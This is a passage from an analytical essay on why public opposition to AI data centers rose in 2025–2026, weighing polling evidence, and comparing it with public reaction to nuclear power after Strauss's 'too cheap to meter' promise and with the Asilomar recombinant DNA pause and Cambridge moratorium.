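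Masley also points to how much and how quickly opinion of data centers has changed. When the news outlet Heatmap polled registered voters in August 2025, they were evenly split on a data center near them. By May 2026, 21% supported one and 71% opposed it. Polls about AI in general show no swing that large, and Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved since 2023. Masley also doesn't think people are using data centers to punish the companies behind them. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings that pollsters ask about. This second point is weaker than the first, because someone can like Amazon's deliveries and still not trust the company to decide how AI will affect their job.

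Masley blames the change on years of news coverage of data centers' water and electricity use, much of it misleading. For example, journalists and politicians repeated a claim that household electricity bills had risen 267%, but the figure referred to a wholesale price at a point on the New York grid near a nuclear plant that had closed. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, likewise writes that in most of the country data centers have probably affected electricity prices less than extreme weather and utilities' other spending have. So even if opponents are thinking only about local harms, many may have read about those harms rather than experienced them. Kasperson and colleagues' account of amplification fits news coverage of these harms at least as well as it fits executives' forecasts.

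Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* provides some support for Masley's explanation. In January 2026, 67% of Americans who had heard a lot about data centers said the centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage could have caused that difference, but people who already disliked data centers may have followed the coverage more closely.

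Masley admits that this conclusion is personally convenient and that the evidence is limited. Masley originally cited a survey as showing that support rose by 31 points when voters learned that a data center would recycle its water, but withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that the figure was the share of people who became more supportive by any amount.

Local officials' explanations also fit Masley's account. Memphis's draft law, which Greenwood describes, is about electricity, backup generators, cooling equipment and water. The debate before Montgomery County's vote was about electricity demand, the environment and utility rates. When Spotlight PA asked political scientists and organisers what drives the opposition, they listed bills, water, noise, land, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies and their billionaire owners, but not unemployment caused by AI.

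### Evidence that people object to AI

People mention AI much more often when a survey lists it as an option. In May 2026, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community, and let them choose any number of items from a list. The most common choices were higher energy or water prices (58.8%) and environmental harm (50.4%). But 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation and 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse, compared with 27.1% who chose new jobs for the community.

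The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports that 65% of about 3,200 Americans opposed a local data center in June. The survey listed five possible influences, including AI development, and close to 80% of opponents said that all five had influenced them. When opponents gave reasons in their own words, they most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". Many people seem to accept AI as a reason when a survey suggests it, but few seem to mention it themselves. It is hard to tell from a survey whether they accept it because it matters to them or because it is easy to agree with one more item.

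Comparing a data center with other unpopular buildings avoids having to ask people for their reasons. University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned people to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. They concluded that people judge each of the other three by its own advantages and disadvantages, but use a proposed data center to judge the whole AI industry. Although random assignment ensures that similar people evaluated each building, they could have judged data centers differently for reasons other than AI, such as how new and unfamiliar the buildings are.

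An earlier survey reached almost the opposite conclusion. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans designed by Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist. Respondents predicted how a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large e-commerce warehouse would each affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Ansolabehere found that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens". About two-thirds expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. But quality of life was twice as important as those prices in explaining whether people supported one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

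Both results could be right, because opinion changed so much between November 2025 and the summer of 2026 that people may have begun to judge data centers differently. The questions also differed. Ansolabehere's list had no item about AI, so respondents who disliked a data center because of AI could express that only through another item. "Quality of life" is vague enough to cover that objection, since it can mean noise, traffic, or whether a place would still feel comfortable to live in.

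Public support also depends partly on what the building is called. Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings* reported in June 2026 that voters strongly supported Amazon distribution centers and traditional factories in their community, and supported a chip factory by 14 points. They solidly opposed data centers, and an AI data center ranked below a nuclear power plant. In polling that Masley discusses, an AI data center also did meaningfully worse than a traditional one, which was already much less popular than other buildings. The label "AI" therefore adds to an existing dislike. Masley points out that the label may also lead people to imagine a bigger building, which is reasonable because AI data centers are often far larger.

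Local harm alone doesn't easily explain why more voters wanted a chip factory than opposed one, since chip factories use a great deal of water. The newest ones also make parts for AI. People may expect a factory to provide many more jobs than a data center. If so, they object to data centers because their town gets too little in return, and neither water use nor a connection to AI would be enough to make them oppose a building that offered more.

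### How many opponents live near a data center?

The most widely reported evidence that views of AI matter to opposition to data centers comes from Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash*, a survey of 6,872 registered voters in May 2026. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). The Week's *The data center backlash* reported that 63% of opponents had a negative view of AI. Miquel Vila, an analyst who tracks disputes over data centers, told Bove that many people now see the buildings as the embodiment of AI and that "what they oppose is AI."

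The 8% figure is low because few Americans know of a data center near their home. Bove reports the same 8% for Americans as a whole, so opponents are about as likely to know of one as anyone else. Many people also live near a data center without knowing it. Pew calculated that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of at least one.

Still, Pew also found that living near a data center has little effect on people's opinion of them, so direct experience is a poor explanation of the backlash. The finding is consistent with either fear of AI or fear of the buildings, because people hear developers' forecasts and news about water and electricity bills wherever they live.

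Experience of data centers seems to have little effect on people's views of them. Virginia has the densest cluster of data centers in the country, and in 2023, 69% of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share has since dropped sharply, but that people have become similarly disillusioned in the rest of the country, where they have much less experience of data centers.

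Milltown advises AI companies on public opinion, so finding that they have an image problem is good for its business. Its estimate of opposition is also unusually low. The table compares four pollsters' results from 2026.

| Poll | When | Support a data center nearby | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 21% | 49% |
| Milltown Partners | May | 38% | 34% |
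| Heatmap | May | 21% | 71% |
| AI Policy Institute | June | 21% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 14% | 61% |

Milltown and Heatmap both surveyed registered voters in May, but their estimates of opposition differ by 37 points. Differences in questions, answer options and recruitment methods can evidently affect results more than several months of real change. Only a pollster that repeats its question can show a trend, so Annenberg's 12-point rise is more informative than any comparison between rows from different pollsters.

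Milltown also found that 49% of voters supported a moratorium on new data centers, though only 34% opposed having a data center near their home. At least 15% therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data center nearby. Axios suggests that such voters may see a temporary halt as leverage to make companies and politicians answer questions about costs, water and who benefits. Candid forecasts could encourage this view by making the stakes seem higher, but so could large electricity bills.

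The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if AI safety rules were attached. Rules about AI models don't reduce a data center's noise or water use, so this drop is hard to explain if people care only about local harms. But any concession might make a project sound better run. The poll could have tested this by also offering the same data center with a promise unrelated to AI, such as a limit on noise.

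### Hidden motives and stable averages

Masley's argument depends on people knowing and reporting their own reasons, but residents at a public hearing have a motive not to report theirs. A planning board can reject a building because of its noise or water use but has no power over unemployment, so someone who fears losing a job to AI would do better to talk about water. Officials who write a moratorium have a similar motive, because they may have to defend it in court as a rule about land use. Testimony at hearings and the text of ordinances may therefore understate fear of AI.

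But people answering an anonymous survey have no planning board to persuade, and most of Gallup's respondents still did not mention AI. Any who had a hidden motive would have to be unaware of it themselves. That is possible, since people often dislike something first and find reasons afterwards, but it is very hard to disprove. Masley observes that commentators who look for a secret motive behind the backlash tend to find whatever they already cared about, whether that is big technology companies, economic growth or the danger of AI.

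Views of AI could have contributed to the rise in opposition to data centers even though Annenberg found that average views of AI were stable. Suppose that 40% of Americans had a negative view of AI in both surveys. In the spring, 60% of this group opposed a local data center. By summer, more of them had connected data centers with AI, and 90% were opposed. This alone would raise opposition in the whole population by 12 points (30% of 40%), the same rise that Annenberg observed, without anyone's view of AI changing. Executives' forecasts might have formed those views years earlier, and news about data centers might then have given people something nearby to oppose.

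We can partly check this explanation against Annenberg's figures for AI users. For total opposition to reach 61%, about 42% of everyone else would have to be opposed. Non-users of AI are much more likely than heavy users to view it negatively, so if the explanation is right, they should be about 12 points more opposed to data centers. The actual difference was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, which is evidence against the explanation but doesn't quite rule it out. A weaker version, in which some of the rise came from people acting on an old dislike of AI, would easily fit the figures.

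This explanation fits young adults best. Pew found that their concern about AI rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, and Annenberg found that they were the age group most opposed to data centers. But concern about AI fell among people aged 50 to 64 over the same two years, and Annenberg found that 57% of people over 65 also opposed data centers. Concern about AI may therefore explain the age gap in opposition better than it explains why most people in every age group are opposed.

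For forecasts to have directly produced a 12-point rise, a gloomy message that reached half of American adults would have to change the minds of 24% of its readers. If it changed the minds of only 6.7%, which is the effect that Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech had on demand for political intervention, national opinion would shift by about 3.4 points.

This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the two numbers measure different things. The 6.7 points are a change in what people wanted from politicians just after one speech, which contained more than a forecast, and the effect soon faded. The 12 points are the rise in opposition to a local data center over four months, when people could have heard dozens of messages. Repeated forecasts might have a larger combined effect than one speech, or almost none if most people had already heard them.

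Annenberg's question about regulation is closer to what Battiston and colleagues measured, and the answers did not change significantly. But the polls could have missed a real increase of 3.4 points, because the margin of error on the change between the spring and summer surveys is roughly 5 points if the two were about the same size. So forecasts may have raised demand for AI regulation by as much as the speech did. Opposition to data centers rose much more, and most of that rise probably came from what people learned or came to believe about data centers in particular.

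### Secrecy, tax breaks and jobs

Some of what people learned was about the developers' conduct. Kerwin Olson, who runs a consumer and environmental group in Indiana, told Fortune (2025) that "folks realize they're getting duped". The article covered Republican areas that were successfully keeping data centers out, and it reported that opposition to data centers had helped Democrats win elections in Virginia and Georgia the month before. All of this happened before most of the 2026 moratoria.

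One complaint about data centers is secrecy. Companies may ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning which company is involved or how much electricity and water the project will use until the decision is nearly final. Heatmap reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker asked the state legislature to regulate these agreements, along with data centers' water and energy use. This secrecy makes a project seem imposed from outside, and Sandman's list of causes of outrage includes coercion and control by others. A company could be candid about AI's effect on employment and still keep its data center plans secret.

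Pritzker also paused Illinois' tax breaks for data centers. In Virginia, over 70% of registered voters oppose exempting data centers from sales tax, and nearly 80% think the companies should pay extra fees because of the electricity they use, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026). These voters object to how data centers are taxed and charged, which a legislature can change without addressing the future of AI.

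Companies and states have often justified tax breaks for data centers by promising local jobs, but a finished data center needs few workers. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana electricity company's report that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. The institute campaigns against the industry, but the electricity company had no obvious reason to make data centers look bad. When people hear that AI will eliminate office jobs and then see that the data center next door will employ almost nobody, the two grievances reinforce each other. A forecast could then increase opposition even among people who would never have opposed AI by itself.

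Developers have responded to the complaints with advertising and money. In late 2025, Meta spent more than $6 million on folksy advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about how data centers help local economies, according to Bove. The advertisements described local benefits rather than warning of mass unemployment, but opposition rose over the following months. It might have risen faster without them. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to pay the electricity costs that their data centers cause. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that companies also owe communities clear information about the projects. That kind of candor would concern the projects' water and power use rather than the future of work.

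In their June survey, the Virginia researchers at the National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would come to about $240 million in a county of median size. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a poor guide to what people would actually accept. But if most opponents would take $10,000, they probably see a data center as a burden that someone should compensate them for. Another 22% would require more than $1 million, and some of them may object to AI itself, which a rebate would not change.

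## Nuclear power: promises of abundance and assurances of safety

Nuclear power's promoters gave the public almost the opposite message to Amodei's about AI. From the 1950s, American officials promised abundance and said reactors were safe. By October 1978, five months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, most Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their community. If warnings cause backlash and reassurance prevents it, nuclear power should have stayed popular at least until a serious accident.

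### What Strauss promised

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". The AEC was the federal agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Strauss's speech was a utopian promise. He also forecast an end to famines, effortless travel and much longer lives, and he mentioned no harms.

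The industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, not the fission that powers today's reactors. He could not have named the AEC's fusion program, which was still secret in 1954, but the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by agency historian Thomas Wellock, finds no support for this reading in Strauss's papers. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with fission. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he discussed fusion in public the next year, he called it a very distant prospect.

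The power companies had not asked for this promise, and much of the industry disowned it at the time. One utility's president called it "a myth", since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and a trade magazine complained that it would make electricity prices harder to explain. Strauss had also told the audience that the predictions were personal. His forecast still became the whole industry's promise, and in 2003 the chairman of the industry's trade association complained that the phrase had "plagued" nuclear power from its early days.

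### Two safety studies and a summary

In 1957, the AEC published WASH-740, its first major study of reactor accidents. It estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage, though the experts consulted for the study thought such an accident extremely unlikely. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later objected that the study assumed a huge release of radioactivity without explaining how it could happen, according to Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022). Also in 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the federal government insured nuclear utilities against damage claims.

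The AEC's publicity was more reassuring than its research. The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) reports a talk in which Wellock described the AEC's campaigns as one-way education stressing that good design would prevent most accidents and contain the rest. In the mid-1960s, the AEC's own safety advisers concluded that a meltdown in one of the new, larger reactors could release radioactivity past the containment. The AEC then had to admit that a disaster was possible, and public trust fell because the admission contradicted its publicity. It had published much the same possibility in 1957, but in a technical report that few people read.

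Officials next tried to reassure the public with statistics. In 1972 the AEC began a study of accident risks, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the final version that October as WASH-1400. The study broke each possible accident into a sequence of failures and estimated how likely each sequence was. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion per year.

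Most people who quoted the study relied on its executive summary. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) notes that people cited the summary extensively as evidence that reactors were extremely safe. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to Hendrie (1979), a letter from the NRC's chairman, the reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They also found that the summary did not convey how bad an accident could be. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report as a summary.

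On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of risk reliable. But it did not reject the study, because it wanted to make more use of Rasmussen's methods, which the reviewers had praised. Some readers missed the distinction, and according to a letter of complaint in the NRC's files, a single sentence on the front page of the press release had discredited the whole study.

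The accident at Three Mile Island followed ten weeks later. The timing was terrible for the regulator, though the accident did not exactly refute the Rasmussen study. In *Nuclear Energy*, an article from the summer of 1979, Weinberg reports that the study put the chance of a meltdown releasing at least a few thousand curies of radioactivity at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors of this type outside the communist countries had by then run for about 500 reactor-years, so by that estimate the chance of such an accident in that time was about 2.5%. Three Mile Island released only 10 to 15 curies of radioactive iodine. Weinberg still concluded that the study had probably underestimated the risk, because it had not accounted for the plant operators' mistakes.

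### Weinberg's warning and its reception

By then, Weinberg had been issuing his own warning for several years. *Reflections on Chernobyl* (Weinberg, 1986) dates it to 1971, and *Science* published it in 1972. "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society," he wrote (quoted in Nuclear Green, 2010). Nuclear scientists offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy and in return asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that society was not used to.

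Weinberg's forecast was close to candid, since it described both a very large benefit and a permanent burden. He wanted many more reactors and had remedies in mind, such as putting them in a few remote places under highly trained staff. He reasoned that at one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would average one every 200 years, which the public might tolerate. Ten thousand reactors would average one every two years, and he did not think public confidence would survive that. The public could therefore be right to worry about the industry's plans even if officials were right that each reactor was safe.

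Weinberg's superiors did not welcome his concern about safety. Representative Chet Holifield, a leading supporter of nuclear power in Congress, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy". *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Roberto and Nestor, 2014) reports that he learned late in 1972 that he would lose his post as director. His concern about safety may not have been the only reason, because he had also annoyed the AEC by promoting a molten-salt reactor when it had chosen a different design. He mentions both disputes in his memoir.

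Critics, by contrast, found the warning useful. In September 1973 the economist Allen Kneese borrowed Weinberg's phrase for a statement to the AEC. *The Faustian Bargain* argued that no cost-benefit analysis could settle whether to leave dangerous waste to people living 200,000 years later. Kneese therefore wanted Congress to decide openly whether to accept the bargain, and he suggested phasing out the existing reactors while researchers worked on alternatives. Weinberg had described the bargain to persuade society to keep its side of it, but Kneese used the description to argue for declining it. Sanders later used AI executives' forecasts in much the same way.

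Kneese also pointed out that a small test of emergency cooling equipment had failed, and that the government's chosen site for storing waste, a salt formation at Lyons, Kansas, had turned out to be full of old drill holes. Other insiders besides Weinberg had doubts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes Daniel Ford, a critic who testified at the AEC's safety hearings in August 1972. Ford found it "personally astonishing" how many people there held views quite different from the commission's official position.

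The warning did not cause a quick collapse in public support. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that Harris polls still showed three supporters for every opponent some years later, when Weinberg called public acceptance the most serious question facing nuclear energy. This is only weak evidence that candor was harmless, because most Americans did not read *Science*.

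### Laws and votes before and after the accident

In the mid-1970s, opponents turned from federal officials to states and voters. The main decisions came in this order:

| Date | Place | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | California | The legislature bars new plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste permanently |
| June 1976 | California | Voters reject Proposition 15, a much stricter measure, by about two to one |
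| November 1978 | Austria | 50.5% vote against opening the finished plant at Zwentendorf |
| March 1979 | Pennsylvania | Accident at Three Mile Island |
| March 1980 | Sweden | Voters choose among three plans, all of which include an eventual phase-out |

California's law and Austria's vote both came before the accident, so it could not have caused them. They also don't show that the public had turned strongly against nuclear power. Proposition 15 would have restricted both existing and new plants unless the federal cap on accident liability was removed and two-thirds of the legislature accepted the plants' safety and waste disposal. Governor Jerry Brown signed the milder law only days before the vote on Proposition 15, which gave undecided voters a reason to think the problem was being dealt with. Six more states also rejected similar measures that November.

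Although its condition sounded temporary, California's law worked as a moratorium for decades because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for power plants' waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. States may not regulate radiation safety, but the court accepted California's explanation that it was protecting ratepayers from the cost of plants with nowhere to put their waste. As with data centers, most supporters may have had a different reason from the one in the legal text.

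Austria's result also had a political cause. The no side won by about 30,000 votes, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his political future to a yes vote. Some conservatives who did not oppose reactors probably voted no in the hope of removing him. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power a month later.

Sweden is the clearest case of the accident helping to bring about a vote, because the Social Democrats stopped opposing a referendum within days. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Sweden and Canada, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Despite the rise in Swedish opposition, 58% of the vote went to the two more gradual plans, which let the country finish and use twelve reactors.

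### What the polls show about promises and accidents

In 1976, more than two decades after Strauss's speech, 48% of Americans still favored building more nuclear plants and 31% were opposed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Promises and reassurance may have helped sustain that support, or people may simply have wanted the electricity.

Support for local plants fell before support for nuclear power in general. In an October 1978 Harris poll, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents two to one, but 56% of respondents opposed a plant in their own community and 35% accepted one. The local result sharply reversed Harris's earlier findings. Another pollster repeated the local question just after the Three Mile Island accident and got nearly the same answers.

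The accident had a larger effect on the national question, but much of it wore off. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to one point soon afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. A critical official report on the accident then lowered it again, and it stood at 12 in January 1980. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points. People who already distrusted the industry saw a near-disaster, while its supporters noted that nobody had been hurt. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) finds in a longer polling series that the public stayed ambivalent until the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which a large majority opposed new plants.

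The wording of poll questions affected the answers more than the accident did. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance the question offered. Between 67% and 75% of respondents approved of a moratorium until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. These were different questions in different polls, so wording may not explain all of the variation. Still, it suggests why California's conditional halt passed easily while Proposition 15 failed.

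### How much framing explains

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, groups the news media's interpretations of nuclear power since 1945 into "packages". The package that equated nuclear power with progress had almost no rivals until the 1970s, and the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 attracted little attention. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, journalists could draw on other packages. One presented nuclear power as a runaway technology, another presented its owners as unaccountable, and a third, the "devil's bargain", closely resembled Weinberg's "Faustian bargain". A *Time* cover cited in Big Think's *Going Nuclear* showed the Three Mile Island plant under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

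People reacted very differently to the two partial meltdowns, which is good evidence that framing affects what an accident means to them. But the Pennsylvania accident also forced officials to make decisions about evacuation while news crews were filming, so framing may not explain the whole difference. Gamson and Modigliani did not think that coverage alone determined opinion, because people also draw on their own experience and what their friends tell them. The two-point change in answers to the safety question supports their view.

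In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* (1983), Cohen and Lichter put more of the blame on the media and activists, arguing that they had taken decisions away from the professionals. Costs are a serious rival explanation. American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978, so orders stopped before the accident. The New York Review of Books puts the price of a standard thousand-megawatt plant at $225 million at the start of 1972, when utilities expected prices to fall. A profile printed with Weinberg's article gives $766 million for the 1,620-megawatt Calvert Cliffs plant, which began operating in 1975. That is about $473 million per thousand megawatts, roughly double the 1972 price before adjusting for inflation. Wellock told the National Academies that most rejected or closed plants failed for economic reasons. But safety rules and legal challenges also raised costs, so public opposition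 contributed to the economic problems.

Weapons help to explain why the public feared radiation so deeply. People had learned of nuclear energy through the bombing of Hiroshima, which had nearly every feature that makes people dread a risk. But weapons don't explain the timing well, because the bomb was thirty years old when opinion turned against nuclear power. Waste explains it better, since the Lyons waste site failed in the early 1970s and California made disposal a condition for new plants in 1976. Strauss's promise was as old as the first power reactors, so it can't have set off the change either, but it gave critics something to measure each disappointment against. Rosa lists the industry's claims of safety, low cost and easy waste disposal among the causes of public mistrust, along with the accidents.

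Presenting nuclear power as a response to climate change did not quickly restore public support. In March 1999, one national poll found 26% in favor of building more plants and 60% opposed. In a poll that month that described nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change, 42% were in favor and 55% opposed. The climate argument seems to have won over people without a firm opinion but few opponents. Majorities eventually came to support nuclear power, and *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2022) reports the highest support in four decades of surveys.

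Presenting nuclear power as ordinary may have done the most harm inside the industry. Weinberg blamed utility executives for believing that a nuclear plant was "just another generating station". They built reactors fairly near cities, as they had built coal plants, to save money on transmission lines. They paid a plant's superintendent about $40,000 a year when a transatlantic airline pilot earned $100,000. Weinberg thought the industry might have avoided many of its later troubles by building reactors on remote sites, among people used to handling radioactivity. Utilities would have had a reason to do this if they had taken his warning seriously.

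## Recombinant DNA: scientists who announced the danger themselves

Weinberg warned about nuclear power largely alone and against his superiors' wishes, but in 1974 the leading developers of recombinant DNA issued a warning together and stopped some of their own experiments. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Because the usual bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, the developers feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

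Some people have concluded from what followed that the scientists caused a needless scare, which led to a moratorium on some of their work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Others think the scientists avoided a lasting and restrictive law because they were candid and offered a concrete plan for containing the danger.

### The letter and the voluntary pause

The alarm began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object that the virus's genes could end up in a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. By the summer of 1973, researchers had found a much easier way to splice DNA, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National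 Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of the study.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join its eleven signers in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to develop safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

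This warning differed from most of the AI executives' warnings. Berg and colleagues described a specific hazard, identified their own field as the possible cause, and proposed a remedy that they could start immediately. Unlike Amodei's token tax, the remedy also required an immediate sacrifice from its proposers, who gave up experiments in a very competitive field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause. That makes it hard to dismiss the letter as a sales pitch, although the technique did have commercial value, and by 1977 Stanford and the University of California had both applied for patents.

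### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether the pause should end. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the pause without the strict categories that one working group had proposed. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that any recommendations would become law. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about their liability for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might get final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines, writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Lederberg.

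*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, using bacteria and viruses that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments should still wait, including any that cloned DNA from highly dangerous germs. The scientists also said that the rules should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

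The NIH turned these principles into guidelines, which it released on June 23, 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
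| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonize the human gut. EK2 strains had genetic changes that would let only about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the lab, and EK3 strains also had to pass safety tests in animals. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies.

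### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in its biology building. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university used a newspaper's classified section to announce a public meeting about the renovation, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to watch the university review it. On June 8, 1976, the *Boston Phoenix* published a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary noticed and brought to Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

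Vellucci knew little molecular biology, but he had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. He suspected that his father had died of a disease contracted while working in Cambridge. He opened the first hearing on the same day that the NIH released its guidelines. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a recording of the hearings, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room did not understand them. He asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any city. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, he recalled that as a boy he had found millions of dead fish in the Charles River. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

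Some of the scientists who had warned of the danger now tried to calm fears about it. Watson and Berg wrote to Vellucci because they feared a complete ban, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. In a letter dated July 2, Berg (1976) called the risks "largely conjectural", said the guidelines were stricter than the evidence required, and asked what "self-appointed vigilante groups" would condemn next. Lederberg likewise called most of the risks "purely conjectural" in *Letter To Vellucci* (1976). Berg's position was consistent with the 1974 letter, which had also said that nobody had demonstrated a risk. But he now treated this uncertainty as a reason to continue, after treating it as a reason to stop in 1974. The new guidelines justified some of that change, though a Cambridge resident could reasonably have found it confusing.

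On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* (1976) by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who wanted a much broader halt. The group complained at the time that less restricted experiments could continue, though Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. The council later added three months, which university scientists accepted, according to Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. It then added another 30 days, so the moratorium lasted about seven months.

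### A review board without researchers

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In the letter announcing its members, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan wrote that he had considered a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because they disagreed about the hazard and most would already have made up their minds. He chose Cambridge residents with no stake in the research, including a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a hospital board's secretary and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes. Sullivan asked them to decide whether P3 research in Cambridge could harm public health there.

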